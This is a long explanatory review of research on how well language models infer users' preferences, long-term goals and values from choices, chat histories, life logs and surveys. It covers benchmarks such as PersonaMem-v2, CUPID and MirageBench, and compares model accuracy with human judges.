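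The ideal observer began by treating every combination of preferences as equally likely. Because the simulated users always chose the flight that best fit their preferences, the observer could use each choice to rule out the combinations that would have led to a different flight. After five rounds, it was right 81% of the time, according to *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary by two of the researchers (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026).

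All the models did considerably worse. They included Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 mini and several open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all from 2024 or early 2025. Most improved little after the first of the five rounds. Telling Gemma 2 9B, one of the smaller models, to reason step by step made no real difference, and neither did giving it 30 rounds. The researchers also had 720 people take the assistant's role. These people improved over the five rounds and ended up slightly less accurate than the larger models.

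The models also had trouble using what they had inferred. Giving Gemma the ideal observer's estimate of the user's preferences barely changed the accuracy of its recommendations. In another test, the researchers asked models to rate how much the user cared about each feature, then calculated which flight best fit those ratings. The calculated flight matched the model's own recommendation less than half of the time, and it was right more often than the recommendation was. A model's description of what a user wants may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will recommend.

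Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to rate their own preferences and then choose flights. The models did well with these users after one round but again failed to improve. The researchers attribute the good start to people's fairly predictable preferences about flights. Van Steenkiste and Linzen write that models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This is a sensible prior, but a model that never updates it will keep making the same mistake with a user who would pay more for a direct flight. Among the simulated users, Gemma did worse the further a user's preferences were from its prior.

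Even the ideal observer was much less accurate with real people than with simulated ones, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated. Some of the errors models make on tests may come from this inconsistency, which better reasoning can't remove.

Training can teach models to update their guesses. Qiu and colleagues trained three small models to imitate the ideal observer, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. The trained models agreed with the ideal observer about 80% of the time, and the improvement carried over to hotel bookings and online shopping. Training on the users' true choices helped less, probably because those choices never show what a reasonable guess looks like when there is little evidence. When the researchers instead added random mistakes, replacing 40% of the true choices with wrong flights picked at random, the trained model was barely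 better than the untrained one.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the three versions of Gemma 2 9B more closely in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The version trained on the ideal observer's guesses agreed with it 84% of the time, the version trained on true choices 69%, and the untrained version about as often as chance. When the first version was wrong, it tended to pick the ideal observer's second choice, so its mistakes were more reasonable. These are all small models from 2024, and a current assistant may be much better at this before any such training.

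Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a language model only to form the prior and leave the updating to ordinary statistics. For example, they describe a Swiss commuter's age, income and travel habits to a model and ask how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel. A program turns the answer into a prior and updates it with Bayes' rule after each choice she makes. They tested the method on seven datasets of real people's choices, mostly from surveys, covering subjects from trains and cars to beer and credit cards. It was up to 18 percentage points more accurate than asking a model to predict choices directly from earlier ones, and never significantly less accurate. Models therefore have difficulty updating on real people's choices as well as those of simulated users.

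Arcanjo and colleagues also found that the model's prior contained little about the individual. On most of the datasets, a prior based only on a description of the choice was almost as useful as one that also used the person's characteristics. The model was far too certain as well. The researchers asked it for a plausible range for each quantity and had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before the system could learn properly from people's choices.

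### Reading past conversations

Users rarely reveal their preferences as clearly as they would in a series of choices between three flights. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can pick up preferences scattered through long chat histories. The researchers used GPT-5 to create 1,000 invented users with more than 20,000 preferences, along with conversations that reveal most of these preferences in passing. For example, a user might ask for help polishing an email that mentions what she likes to eat. At the end of the history, the user asks a new question, and the model has to pick the one answer out of four that suits her. All four answers are reasonable, so guessing would score 25%. In a second version of the test, the model writes its own answer and GPT-5 judges it.

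The researchers tested OpenAI models from 2025. GPT-5 variants scored between 40% and 55%, and the paper's abstract gives a range of 37% to 48% for frontier models in general. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed irrelevant conversations and cut the history to a quarter of its length, so long histories weren't the main obstacle. GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, which are strong at reasoning, did best, so the difficulty seems to be interpreting the clues.

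Accuracy varied with the kind of preference. These figures are averages across all the models:

| The preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| fits a stereotype about people like the user | 48.9% |
| is neutral | 41.6% |
| goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |
| has stayed the same | 40.1% |
| has changed over time | 35.4% |
| is the user's own | 42.1% |
| is someone else's, and the model must not credit it to the user | 17.5% |

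The 16-point gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences suggests that the models relied heavily on their priors. Both kinds of conversation contained evidence of the user's preferences, and an ideal observer would have let it override the stereotype. The average in the last row is lower than guessing would score on the multiple-choice questions, although results varied widely around it. A model that took the words of a pasted-in letter for Ruth's own would be making this kind of mistake.

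Jiang and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 18,000 similar questions. It scored 53.8% on the multiple-choice version, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. Another version, which kept short notes on the user and answered using only those notes, scored 55.2%. But the training questions came from the same process as the test questions, so the model may have learned the style of the test as well as how to infer users' preferences.

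The published scores are old, and a current model may well do better. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (September 2026) still used the original results for the GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 families for comparison.

Preferences can also depend on the situation. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, but to embrace computational ones when writing with Dr. Park. A model that recorded "prefers classical methods" as a general fact about this user would be wrong whenever the user wrote with Dr. Park.

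*CUPID* contains 756 invented histories, each with eight earlier chats and a new request. In the chats, the user keeps giving feedback that hints at a preference without stating it, until the assistant's answer is satisfactory. The model must then describe the preference that applies to the new request. GPT-4o breaks this description and the true preference into separate points and compares them.

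None of the ten models, all from early 2025 or before, had a precision above 50% or a recall above 65%. The best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a precision of 49.1% and a recall of 64.6%. A typical preference in the test has about three points. At these rates, the model would find about two of them and add about two that aren't part of the preference.

Much of the error came from using irrelevant chats. When Kim and colleagues showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the chats that involved the relevant preference, its precision rose to 69.6% and its recall to 84.5%. They also read 50 of the worst answers each from DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1 had taken a preference from an unrelated context in 86% of its sampled answers. Llama did this in 40% of its sampled answers, and in another 50% it only repeated something from the new request or offered common sense.

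In *CUPID*, most models did best with users whose preferences had changed, which seems to contradict the result from *PersonaMem-v2*. The reason appears to be that models give more weight to recent chats. The chats that show a changed preference tend to come near the end of the history in *CUPID*, so this weighting often leads to the right answer. The same weighting would cause errors with a user who had made an exception the day before.

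These models applied a known preference much more easily than Gemma did in the flight test. When Kim and colleagues told Claude 3.7 Sonnet the true preference, the average rating of its answers rose from 7.2 to 9.6 out of 10. They also replaced the earlier chats with summaries, as an assistant's memory might. This helped weak models considerably but strong ones only a little, probably because the summaries left out useful details.

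### Records of real people's lives

Both of these tests use invented users, and real people may be harder or easier to read. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses daily-life logs that 42 people kept for 28 to 44 days, covering things like food, work, exercise and shopping. The participants also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers asked 54 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict these answers.

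Given only the logs, the best model predicted 55.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. When models also had a description of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers, the best result was 73.2%. The logs contributed much more than the descriptions, so what people did was better evidence of their preferences than how they described themselves.

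Even with a month of logs from someone's life, the newest models still got many answers wrong, but these results don't measure how well an assistant can infer someone's preferences and goals from a chat. About half of the events in the logs are synthetic. The researchers added them to fill gaps and planted clues in them based on the survey answers, which should make the task easier. But few people would answer 100 such questions the same way twice, so probably no observer could get a perfect score.

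Models can do better when the records point clearly to one answer. *MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. In 11 of its tasks, the agent has to work out an unstated habit from many records, as in "what do I usually tip?" Anthropic's Opus got nine of these tasks completely right (82%) and GPT-5.5 got five (45%). With so few tasks, the size of the gap is uncertain. A usual tip is also much simpler to infer than a preference that changes depending on who the user is with.

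### When the model may ask

A model can also draw out useful evidence by asking questions that users with different goals would answer differently. Asking Ruth whether she would take the job without the shares would help show whether money or interesting work attracts her, while asking whether she is excited about the move would not. Qiu and colleagues found a similar effect when they selected sets of flights that made each choice as revealing as possible. The ideal observer became almost perfect, but the untrained version of Gemma could not make use of the better evidence and did no better than before.

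*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find hidden preferences by asking questions. GPT-4o played users who had one to three preferences and mentioned them only when a question called for it. The assistant was GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B. It asked up to ten questions, one per turn, and wrote a full answer to the user's request after each reply. A second copy of GPT-4o checked each answer, and the conversation ended once an answer met all of the user's preferences.

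Results depended strongly on the topic. The ranges below run from the worst to the best of the four models, and a failed conversation counts as ten questions.

| Topic | Success with one preference | Success with three | Average questions with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 93–100% | 87–93% | 2.3–5.2 |
| Personal finance | 80–87% | 70–87% | 4.4–6.6 |
| Pet ownership | 80–93% | 67–73% | 4.8–6.0 |
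| Restaurants | 77–90% | 20–67% | 6.1–8.8 |
| Shopping | 53–73% | 17–50% | 7.6–9.1 |

A model can miss a simple preference. In one example, a user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asks about cuisine, then fine or casual dining, then dietary restrictions, so it learns that the user avoids spicy food from its third question. Qwen2.5 7B asks about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from one region and festivals before it asks about diet in its fifth question.

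In the most common errors, the model discovered a preference but neglected or contradicted it later in the conversation, or applied it only partially in the final answer.

It is hard to say how much the questions helped, because the study has no condition in which the assistant answers without asking any. Some answers may have met the user's preferences by luck, especially as the assistant could make up to ten attempts. This could explain part of the high success rate in medical care, where a careful general answer might satisfy many users. Other models reviewed the judge's work and found that it had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations. The rules also forced the assistant to ask a question every turn, so the study doesn't show how many questions a model would ask without that rule.

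A user's comments on a draft can be even more useful than answers to questions. In one experiment, the assistant showed the user a draft summary along with each question, and the user could criticise the draft instead of answering. GPT-4o mini's success rate on patent summaries rose from 64% to 100%. Tsaknakis and colleagues consider this kind of user unrealistic, because people rarely stay so engaged or know their own preferences so well. That may be true of someone with a quick question, but people working on a document with an assistant often comment on drafts.

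### Do the tests reach long-term aims?

Most of these tests measure whether a model can give a suitable answer to the user's request, and few require the model to work out what the user is ultimately trying to achieve.

| Test | What the model has to infer | Level of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight choices (Qiu and colleagues) | How much the user cares about price, stops and so on | Request |
| Hidden preferences (Tsaknakis and colleagues) | What a good answer has to include or avoid | Request |
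| *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang and colleagues) | Which answer suits the user's tastes and circumstances | Request |
| *CUPID* (Kim and colleagues) | What the user expects when a particular person, place or tool is involved | Request, and sometimes the project |
| *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang and colleagues) | Lasting preferences in daily life | Request; the preferences last, but they aren't aims |

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the successor to *PersonaMem-v2*, comes closer to covering long-term aims. GPT-5.5 built its 200 detailed users from records of social media activity such as likes, saves and skipped posts. Each user has "hidden personas", which are meant to explain why the user likes certain things. But the records contain no statements by the users about themselves. GPT-5.5 inferred the motives, guided by psychological theories, so a model that agrees with them has matched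 another model's guess about a person who never confirmed it.

None of these tests compares a model's answer with a long-term goal a real user has stated. A direct test could ask people about their goals, have a model infer those goals from their chats, and then check both the stated and inferred goals against the decisions people make over the following year. Until someone runs such a test, accuracy on preferences is a poor guide to accuracy on long-term goals, which is probably lower.

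One reason to expect lower accuracy is the number of possible aims. Tsaknakis and colleagues also had their models play Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o mini identified 93% of the objects when it knew they were fruits, but only 20% when it didn't know the category. A request for a resignation letter, like most requests, narrows down its own purpose much more than it narrows down what the user wants from the next twenty years.

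The other reason is that a single conversation usually contains only weak evidence about a user's aim. Suppose two aims are equally likely at first, and each piece of evidence is 1.2 times as likely under one as under the other. It would take 12 pieces, all favouring the same aim, to raise its probability to about 90%, because 1.2^12 is about 9, and odds of 9 to 1 are 90%. The pieces would also have to be independent, and five questions about mortgage rates in the same week may all have been prompted by one letter from the bank.

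The rules for building *PersonaMem-v3* reflect this need for repeated evidence. A short-term interest needed an evidence score of 3. A long-term preference needed a score of 20 if it rested on explicit actions, such as likes and saves, which counted for one point each. If the evidence was only implicit, such as watching a video to the end, the preference needed a score of 50, and each action counted for half a point.

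## How well do models infer what a user values?

If a user named Ruth says she wants to see her daughter's play, most readers would say she is expressing the Schwartz value of benevolence. Recognising this isn't enough to determine how much benevolence matters to Ruth compared with achievement or security. People bring up values they hold only weakly, repeat values they disagree with, and go for weeks without mentioning values they hold strongly. Recognising the value a text expresses is therefore a different task from working out what its writer values overall, and researchers test the two separately.

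### Recognising a value in a text

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) tested 21 model versions on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. One text includes the advice "you have to study and gain knowledge on your own", and the correct answer is self-direction. The models saw the names of the values without definitions and had to rank the three that fitted best. The paper discusses small and medium-sized models that anyone can download.

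One model often failed to give a usable answer. Together, the other 20 picked the correct value as their first choice 68.3% of the time and included it in their three choices 89.2% of the time. Random guessing would score 10% and 30%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9% right with its first choice.

Two people also labeled each text. They agreed on 62.4% of the texts, and a single person's label matched the correct answer 78.1% of the time. By this measure, the typical model did somewhat worse than a person and the best model did better. But the correct answers came from two other models, and the test included only texts for which both had picked the same value. This favours clear cases and perhaps also texts that models interpret the same way. Ambiguous texts explain little of the error, because accuracy rose only to 70.6% on the 611 texts where both people agreed with the correct answer.

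About half of the models' wrong answers (50.9%) were next to the correct value on Schwartz's circle. The share would have been 24.4% if the models had made their errors at random while still favouring the same labels overall. Several of the errors went mainly in one direction.

| Value in the text | Value the models chose instead | How often | How often they made the reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
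| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

In the first row, the models mistook a concern for everyone's rights for kindness towards particular people. In the last row, they mistook respect for an inherited custom for obedience. If a user keeps a religious fast for her grandmother's sake, an assistant that made the second error might conclude that she likes following rules, and then advise her poorly about a job with a strict employer.

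The rates of these errors varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labeled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labeled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Two assistants built on different models could therefore infer different values from the same message.

The three values that make up openness to change accounted for 30% of the texts but about 35% of the models' answers, while the conservation values accounted for 30% of the texts and 27% of the answers. Because one-sided errors like these don't cancel out, a system that profiled a user by counting such labels would make her look more adventurous and less traditional than her messages did.

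### When readers disagree

Ordinary social-media posts are harder, partly because people disagree about which values they express. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans to each rate 30 posts from X on how strongly they expressed each of the 19 Schwartz values, from 0 to 6. Although all the raters had been trained and had passed a short test, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only .201. For example, everyone agreed that a post saying that not all disabilities are visible expressed concern for others in general and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what we can tell from someone's appearance, and others saw no humility in it.

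The correlation is low partly because of how agreement is measured. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero. If one reader marks only humility and another marks only tolerance, they agree on the other 17 values, but their correlation is slightly negative. The correlation is therefore more useful for comparing readers with one another than for judging any one of them on its own.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did a little worse than a randomly chosen person. Its correlation with people's ratings averaged .165, and rose to .294 after further training on posts that people had largely agreed about. The best result, .334, came from a system that also used 25 ratings from the reader whose judgments it was predicting.

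Readers seem to see their own values in what they read. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly a person held the value helped to predict whether they would find it in a post. The personalised system did well because it learned these differences between readers, so it predicts how a given reader will interpret a post. Epstein and colleagues did not ask the posts' writers what they meant or valued.

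Studies usually count a model as having recognised a value correctly when it agrees with the labels some readers gave. Some researchers no longer treat such labels as the truth. Milkova and Rudnev (2026) used models to label values in posts on the Russian social network VKontakte and compared the results with experts' labels, but they treated the experts' labels as an interpretation with its own uncertainty.

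### From texts to a person

Even perfect labels for every message would not show what a person values overall, because people talk about what is happening to them. Someone looking for a job talks about work every day, however much they value it. After seeing what an AI had inferred from her chats, one participant in the study by Yun and colleagues said, "my job is just a certain part of my life."

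That study is the fullest test so far of whether a model can infer someone's values from casual conversation. The researchers recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. Over an average of 24 days, each sent about 159 messages to "Day", the bot running on Claude Sonnet 4, on topics including rodeos, Thai food, video games and guilt over unfinished PhD work. Each also filled in the 57-item questionnaire for the 19 Schwartz values. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each person's chats and answered the same 57 questions as if it were that person. It scored each item from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") and gave its confidence level and evidence.

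Day was closer to the "acquaintance" bot that Peters and colleagues tested than to their plain assistant. Day posed as a human friend and had instructions to keep learning about the participant. Before each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the earlier chats and wrote a strategy for Day to use in the next one. One version of Gemini's instructions included looking for the person's core motivations, fears and values. An assistant that someone uses for spreadsheets and emails would probably learn less.

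Gemini matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point of it 63.6% of the time. Choosing randomly from 1 to 6 would give an exact match about 17% of the time, so Gemini did better than chance. But random choice is easy to beat. A program that always answered 4 would be within one point whenever the participant answered 3, 4 or 5, and might come close to Gemini's 63.6%.

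Yun and colleagues also report a weighted kappa for each value. This version of kappa penalises large misses more than small ones, and 0 still means no better than chance. These are six of the 19 values:

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | .48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | .41 |
| Caring for people close to oneself | 47.6% | 76.2% | .33 |
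| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | .15 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | .08 |
| Independent thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | .01 |

The percentages can mislead. For independent thought, Gemini came within one point on three-quarters of the answers, far more often than for humility, yet its kappa was almost zero. This is probably because nearly everyone says it is important to form their own opinions, so predicting a high score is usually about right for any user. Participants differed more on humility, and Gemini picked up some of those differences. Across all 19 values, the kappas average about .25.

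Gemini tended to overestimate how much participants valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Similarly, the models tested on Russian texts overstated openness to change and understated conservation. Yun and colleagues suspect that the models acquired this bias in training. The participants' choice of topics may also have contributed. Only 6% of the 2,207 topics that the researchers' software found in the chats fell under "culture", so Gemini often had little evidence about customs or religion.

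Gemini could also be inconsistent. Three questions ask whether it matters to the person to have the power that money brings, to be wealthy, and to own expensive things. People who agree with one usually agree with the others, but Gemini's answers showed no such pattern.

### What a correlation of .58 can show

The study found a rank correlation of about .58 between the values Gemini inferred and the ones participants reported. Its meaning depends on how the researchers calculated it, but the paper gives no formula. The paper describes the correlation as "aggregated" and "at the value level", which suggests that they averaged the inferred and reported scores across all 20 participants for each of the 19 values, then correlated the two sets of averages. They could instead have calculated a correlation for each participant and averaged those.

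An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a model knows nothing about three users and gives all of them the same scores.

| | Benevolence | Security | Power | Rank correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Sam | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Tom | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Average of the three | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| The model's scores for everyone | 5 | 4 | 2 | |

Suppose a model predicts the same values for Ruth, Tom and Sam, and its prediction exactly matches the average of their actual values. If a researcher averages the users before calculating the correlation, the model scores a perfect 1. Calculating a correlation for each user and then averaging gives .67, which still looks fairly high. But the model can't distinguish between the three users, so it would give Sam, who puts security first, the same advice as Ruth and Tom.

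A pooled correlation of .58 would show that Gemini's estimates roughly matched what people like these participants tend to value. An average of separate correlations for each participant would show that Gemini ranked a person's values roughly correctly on average, though much of that accuracy could come from following the typical ranking. Neither result would show that Gemini could distinguish one participant's values from another's.

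Real people resemble one another enough for this to matter. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses questionnaires from 959 people chosen to represent the US population. Many of their profiles were so similar that, for their tests, the researchers selected 152 that differed as much as possible.

The kappas are better evidence on this question because each one measures agreement on a single value across different people. They suggest that Gemini could tell participants apart to some extent on humility and achievement, but hardly at all on the security of society or independent thought. They may slightly understate how well Gemini did this, since a model that rates everyone too low on tradition gets a lower kappa even if it ranks people correctly.

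### Reading silence as indifference

Participant P6 answered 5, or "like me", to a questionnaire item about whether it is important to him that his country is secure and stable. Gemini gave him a 2 and explained, in his voice, that he didn't really think about this. The subject had never come up in his chats, and he had sent Day only 70 messages, the fewest of anyone in the study.

P6 then read the explanation and began to doubt his answer. "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it," he said. Yun and colleagues see this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. He may also have learned something about himself, since people sometimes overstate their values on questionnaires. But not thinking about national security is weak evidence of not caring about it. Someone in a stable country may rarely have to choose between its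 stability and anything else, and so has little reason to think about it.

Gemini could have learned little from the user's silence about national security. Suppose that 70% of people care about it and that, in a month of chat with a friend, 5% of those people would bring it up, as would 1% of everyone else. The probability of silence is then 95% if the user cares and 99% if he doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a month of silence should lower the probability that he cares from 70% to 69%.

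A user's silence about a value is informative when people who care about it would almost certainly have mentioned it. If 80% of people who care deeply about their religion would mention it within a month, and 1% of other people would, a month of silence should lower the probability that a user cares deeply about their religion from 70% to 32%. To interpret silence correctly, a model has to estimate how often people talk about each value, which depends on what they use the assistant for.

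The test probably encouraged the error, because Gemini had to score every question from 1 to 6 and had no option for missing evidence. *Value Faces* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that infers values from people's conversations. In pilot tests, models gave low ratings to values that people had not discussed. The researchers then added a "No data" option so that these values would not be counted as weak.

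A model can sometimes infer a value that a user never mentions. Another participant had also answered 5 to the question about national security, and Gemini inferred the same score from his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was struck that it gave him a 5 rather than a 6, because he had also talked about the horrors that war games depict and did not consider himself overtly patriotic.

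The same method went wrong when Gemini relied on trivial evidence. It gave one participant a 2 for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. He had given himself a 5 and called the reasoning "super forced". A woman who had described herself as almost embarrassed to exist got a 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, with 95% confidence. She had given herself a 3, explaining that she didn't really care what others thought of her. Gemini correctly recognised her shyness but drew the wrong conclusion about what she valued.

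### What participants made of it

Participants chose blind between the questionnaire's chart and Gemini's before they saw any of these explanations, and 15 of the 20 (75%) chose the questionnaire's. If the charts had been equally convincing, 15 or more would have done so only about one time in 50, so people probably could tell the difference. The choice doesn't show how wrong Gemini's chart was, since a person can prefer one of two accurate charts.

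Of the five who chose Gemini's chart, one realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that Korean respondents tend to choose middle answers, and said she would be more opinionated if she took the questionnaire again. A third felt that Gemini had done best on the questions where his answer depended on the situation. Some of the disagreement between Gemini and the participants therefore came from errors in the questionnaire answers. One woman hesitated over the item about a secure and stable country because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican.

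In another part of the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions in each participant's place, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. It wrote four answers to each question, and participants rated how much each one sounded like them without knowing how it was produced.

| What the model worked from | Average rating, from 0% (not like me at all) to 100% (very much like me) |
|---|---|
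| The participant's chats | 77% |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random value scores | 51% |
| Instructions to be the participant's opposite | 35% |

The answers based on random values were rated halfway up the scale, so people can evidently see much of themselves in a pleasant, sensible answer that has nothing to do with them. The answers in the first two rows scored well above that, so the model had captured something about the participants. But part of the advantage may come from style, because the answers based on chats also copied the person's way of writing, and a single rating covered both content and style. On the question about wealth, where personal details mattered less, the questionnaire version did slightly better than the chat version.

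By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. This is weak evidence that the inferences were accurate, because participants had just spent up to 50 minutes comparing charts and reading detailed explanations written in their own voice, and several had revised their view of themselves as a result.

### Predicting one person's answers to a survey

More of the evidence comes from surveys, where researchers can give a model some of a person's answers and ask it to predict the rest. The model does not have to extract values from conversation, because it sees the person's views stated outright.

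In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built a test called IndieValueCatalog from the World Values Survey. The survey asks people around the world about religion, politics, trust, work and family, and the researchers turned their answers into statements such as "I feel very secure these days". For each of 800 people, they gave a model 200 statements that the person had chosen and had it predict the person's choices on other questions. Random guessing would have been right 45% of the time.

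The models, from 2023 and 2024, scored between about 55% and 65%. GPT-4o scored 63.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.7%. Always choosing the most common answer worldwide, without considering the individual, scored 65.0%, slightly higher than either model.

GPT-4o's score rose from 54.8% when it knew nothing about the person to 60.6% with 50 statements and 63.5% with 200. A description of the person's demographics, such as age, country and income, gave 60.3%, about the same as 50 statements. But when the researchers offered more finely graded answers, GPT-4o did worse with 200 statements (35.6%) than with the demographic description alone (40.7%), and always choosing the most common answer would have scored higher than either (48.7%).

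Models not trained for this task were limited mainly by how they used the statements, which contained much more information than GPT-4o used. The researchers were right 73.7% of the time when they chose the majority answer among the survey respondents whose answers most resembled the person's. Training on other people's answers raised the accuracy of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 54.3% to 74.7%.

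Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but in a more recent comparison they still did no better than simple statistics. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares four models with a table that predicts a person's survey answers from their demographic group. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best model, a version of Anthropic's Sonnet, tied with it, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama was right 49.6% of the time. On World Values Survey questions, all four models were 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the table.

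The table had an advantage because it summarized real answers to the same questions, while the models had to rely on a general impression of what people believe. Four models are also too few to show what the strongest current ones could do. But an assistant talking to a new user, like these models, starts from an impression of what such people value. If that impression is less accurate than a table of survey results, the assistant has to use the first few things the user says to correct it before it can learn anything more.

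### How well people do it

Nobody knows another person's values perfectly, so a fair standard for a model is how well people judge one another's values. Dobewall and colleagues found a correlation of .47 between people's reports of their own values and reports by others who knew them well. That figure is for Schwartz's four larger groups of values, such as conservation and self-enhancement. For six groups of values specific to the culture they studied, the median correlation was .50. Gemini had the harder task of judging all 19 values separately, and neither figure measures how well friends can do that.

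These correlations measure how well friends can tell people apart, so the closest comparison in the chat study is Gemini's average kappa of .25, not its correlation of .58. By the arcsine formula, a judge with a correlation of .47 would place 66 people in 100 on the correct side of the median, and one with a correlation of .25 would place 58. The real gap may be smaller, because Gemini's constant errors lowered its kappa and single questionnaire answers are noisier than scores averaged over a whole group of values. A direct comparison would have friends and a model judge the same people with the same questionnaire, but Yun and colleagues did not ask the participants' friends.

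When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors ask relatives which treatments the patients would have wanted. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations, and their relatives or other representatives tried to predict the answers. The predictions were correct about two-thirds of the time.

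Guessing between two possible answers would be right half the time, so the relatives were about a third of the way from guessing to being right every time. They had often known the patient for decades. Their task was also narrower than inferring a value, because it concerned one treatment in one situation. A daughter may know that her father values his independence and still not know whether he would accept a ventilator to keep it.

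## How often do models assert things about users that the conversation does not support?

Assistants often make claims about a user while doing something else. For example, a model that drafts a cover letter for Ruth may describe her as a natural leader, and one that keeps notes on her may record that she dislikes office politics. Researchers judge such claims by their textual support, and say that a model has *over-inferred* if what the user said doesn't justify the claim.

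### Three facts and six requests

The largest count comes from *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, August 2026), which uses a test called MirageBench, built around 150 invented users. Each user has a profile of 15 attributes, such as job, hobbies, diet and living situation, but the model sees only three things the user has said. One user, Alex, works as a software engineer at a start-up in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee.

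Each user then makes six requests. The model has to write a dating profile, plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city, write a letter of recommendation, choose a $100 birthday present, describe the user's home, and say what stresses the user most in life. The researchers told the models to be "specific and personalized".

A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as judge. It split every answer into individual claims about the user and put each claim into one of four classes. Suppose Ruth has told an assistant only that she is leaving an insurance company for a start-up, that her daughter is in a school play, and that she has a mortgage. If she asked what stresses her most, the answer might contain claims of all four kinds:

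| Class | Meaning | What a model might tell Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | You have a mortgage to pay |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | You need a regular income |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | Like most working mothers, you feel guilty about your hours |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | You and your sister argue about money |

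The over-inference rate is the share of claims that were fabricated or based on stereotypes. Over 143,616 claims, the average rate for the 12 models was 41.6%, made up of 31.1% fabricated claims and 10.5% stereotypes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 35.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 35.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.5%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, had the highest rate, at 48.7%. On average, 25.9% of claims restated something the user had said.

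Stronger models did better, but not by much. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, over-inferred in 45.1% of its claims, less than seven points more than GPT-5.5. The type of request made a much bigger difference:

| Request | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe my home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
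| Say what stresses me most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday present | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

A model can choose a present for Alex from what Alex has said, such as a chalk bag for climbing. The conversation contains no information about Alex's home, so when a model describes it, the model relies on what it associates with software engineers or makes up the lighting and furniture. Letters of recommendation normally list achievements, and the models added some that were not in the conversation, such as having mentored junior colleagues.

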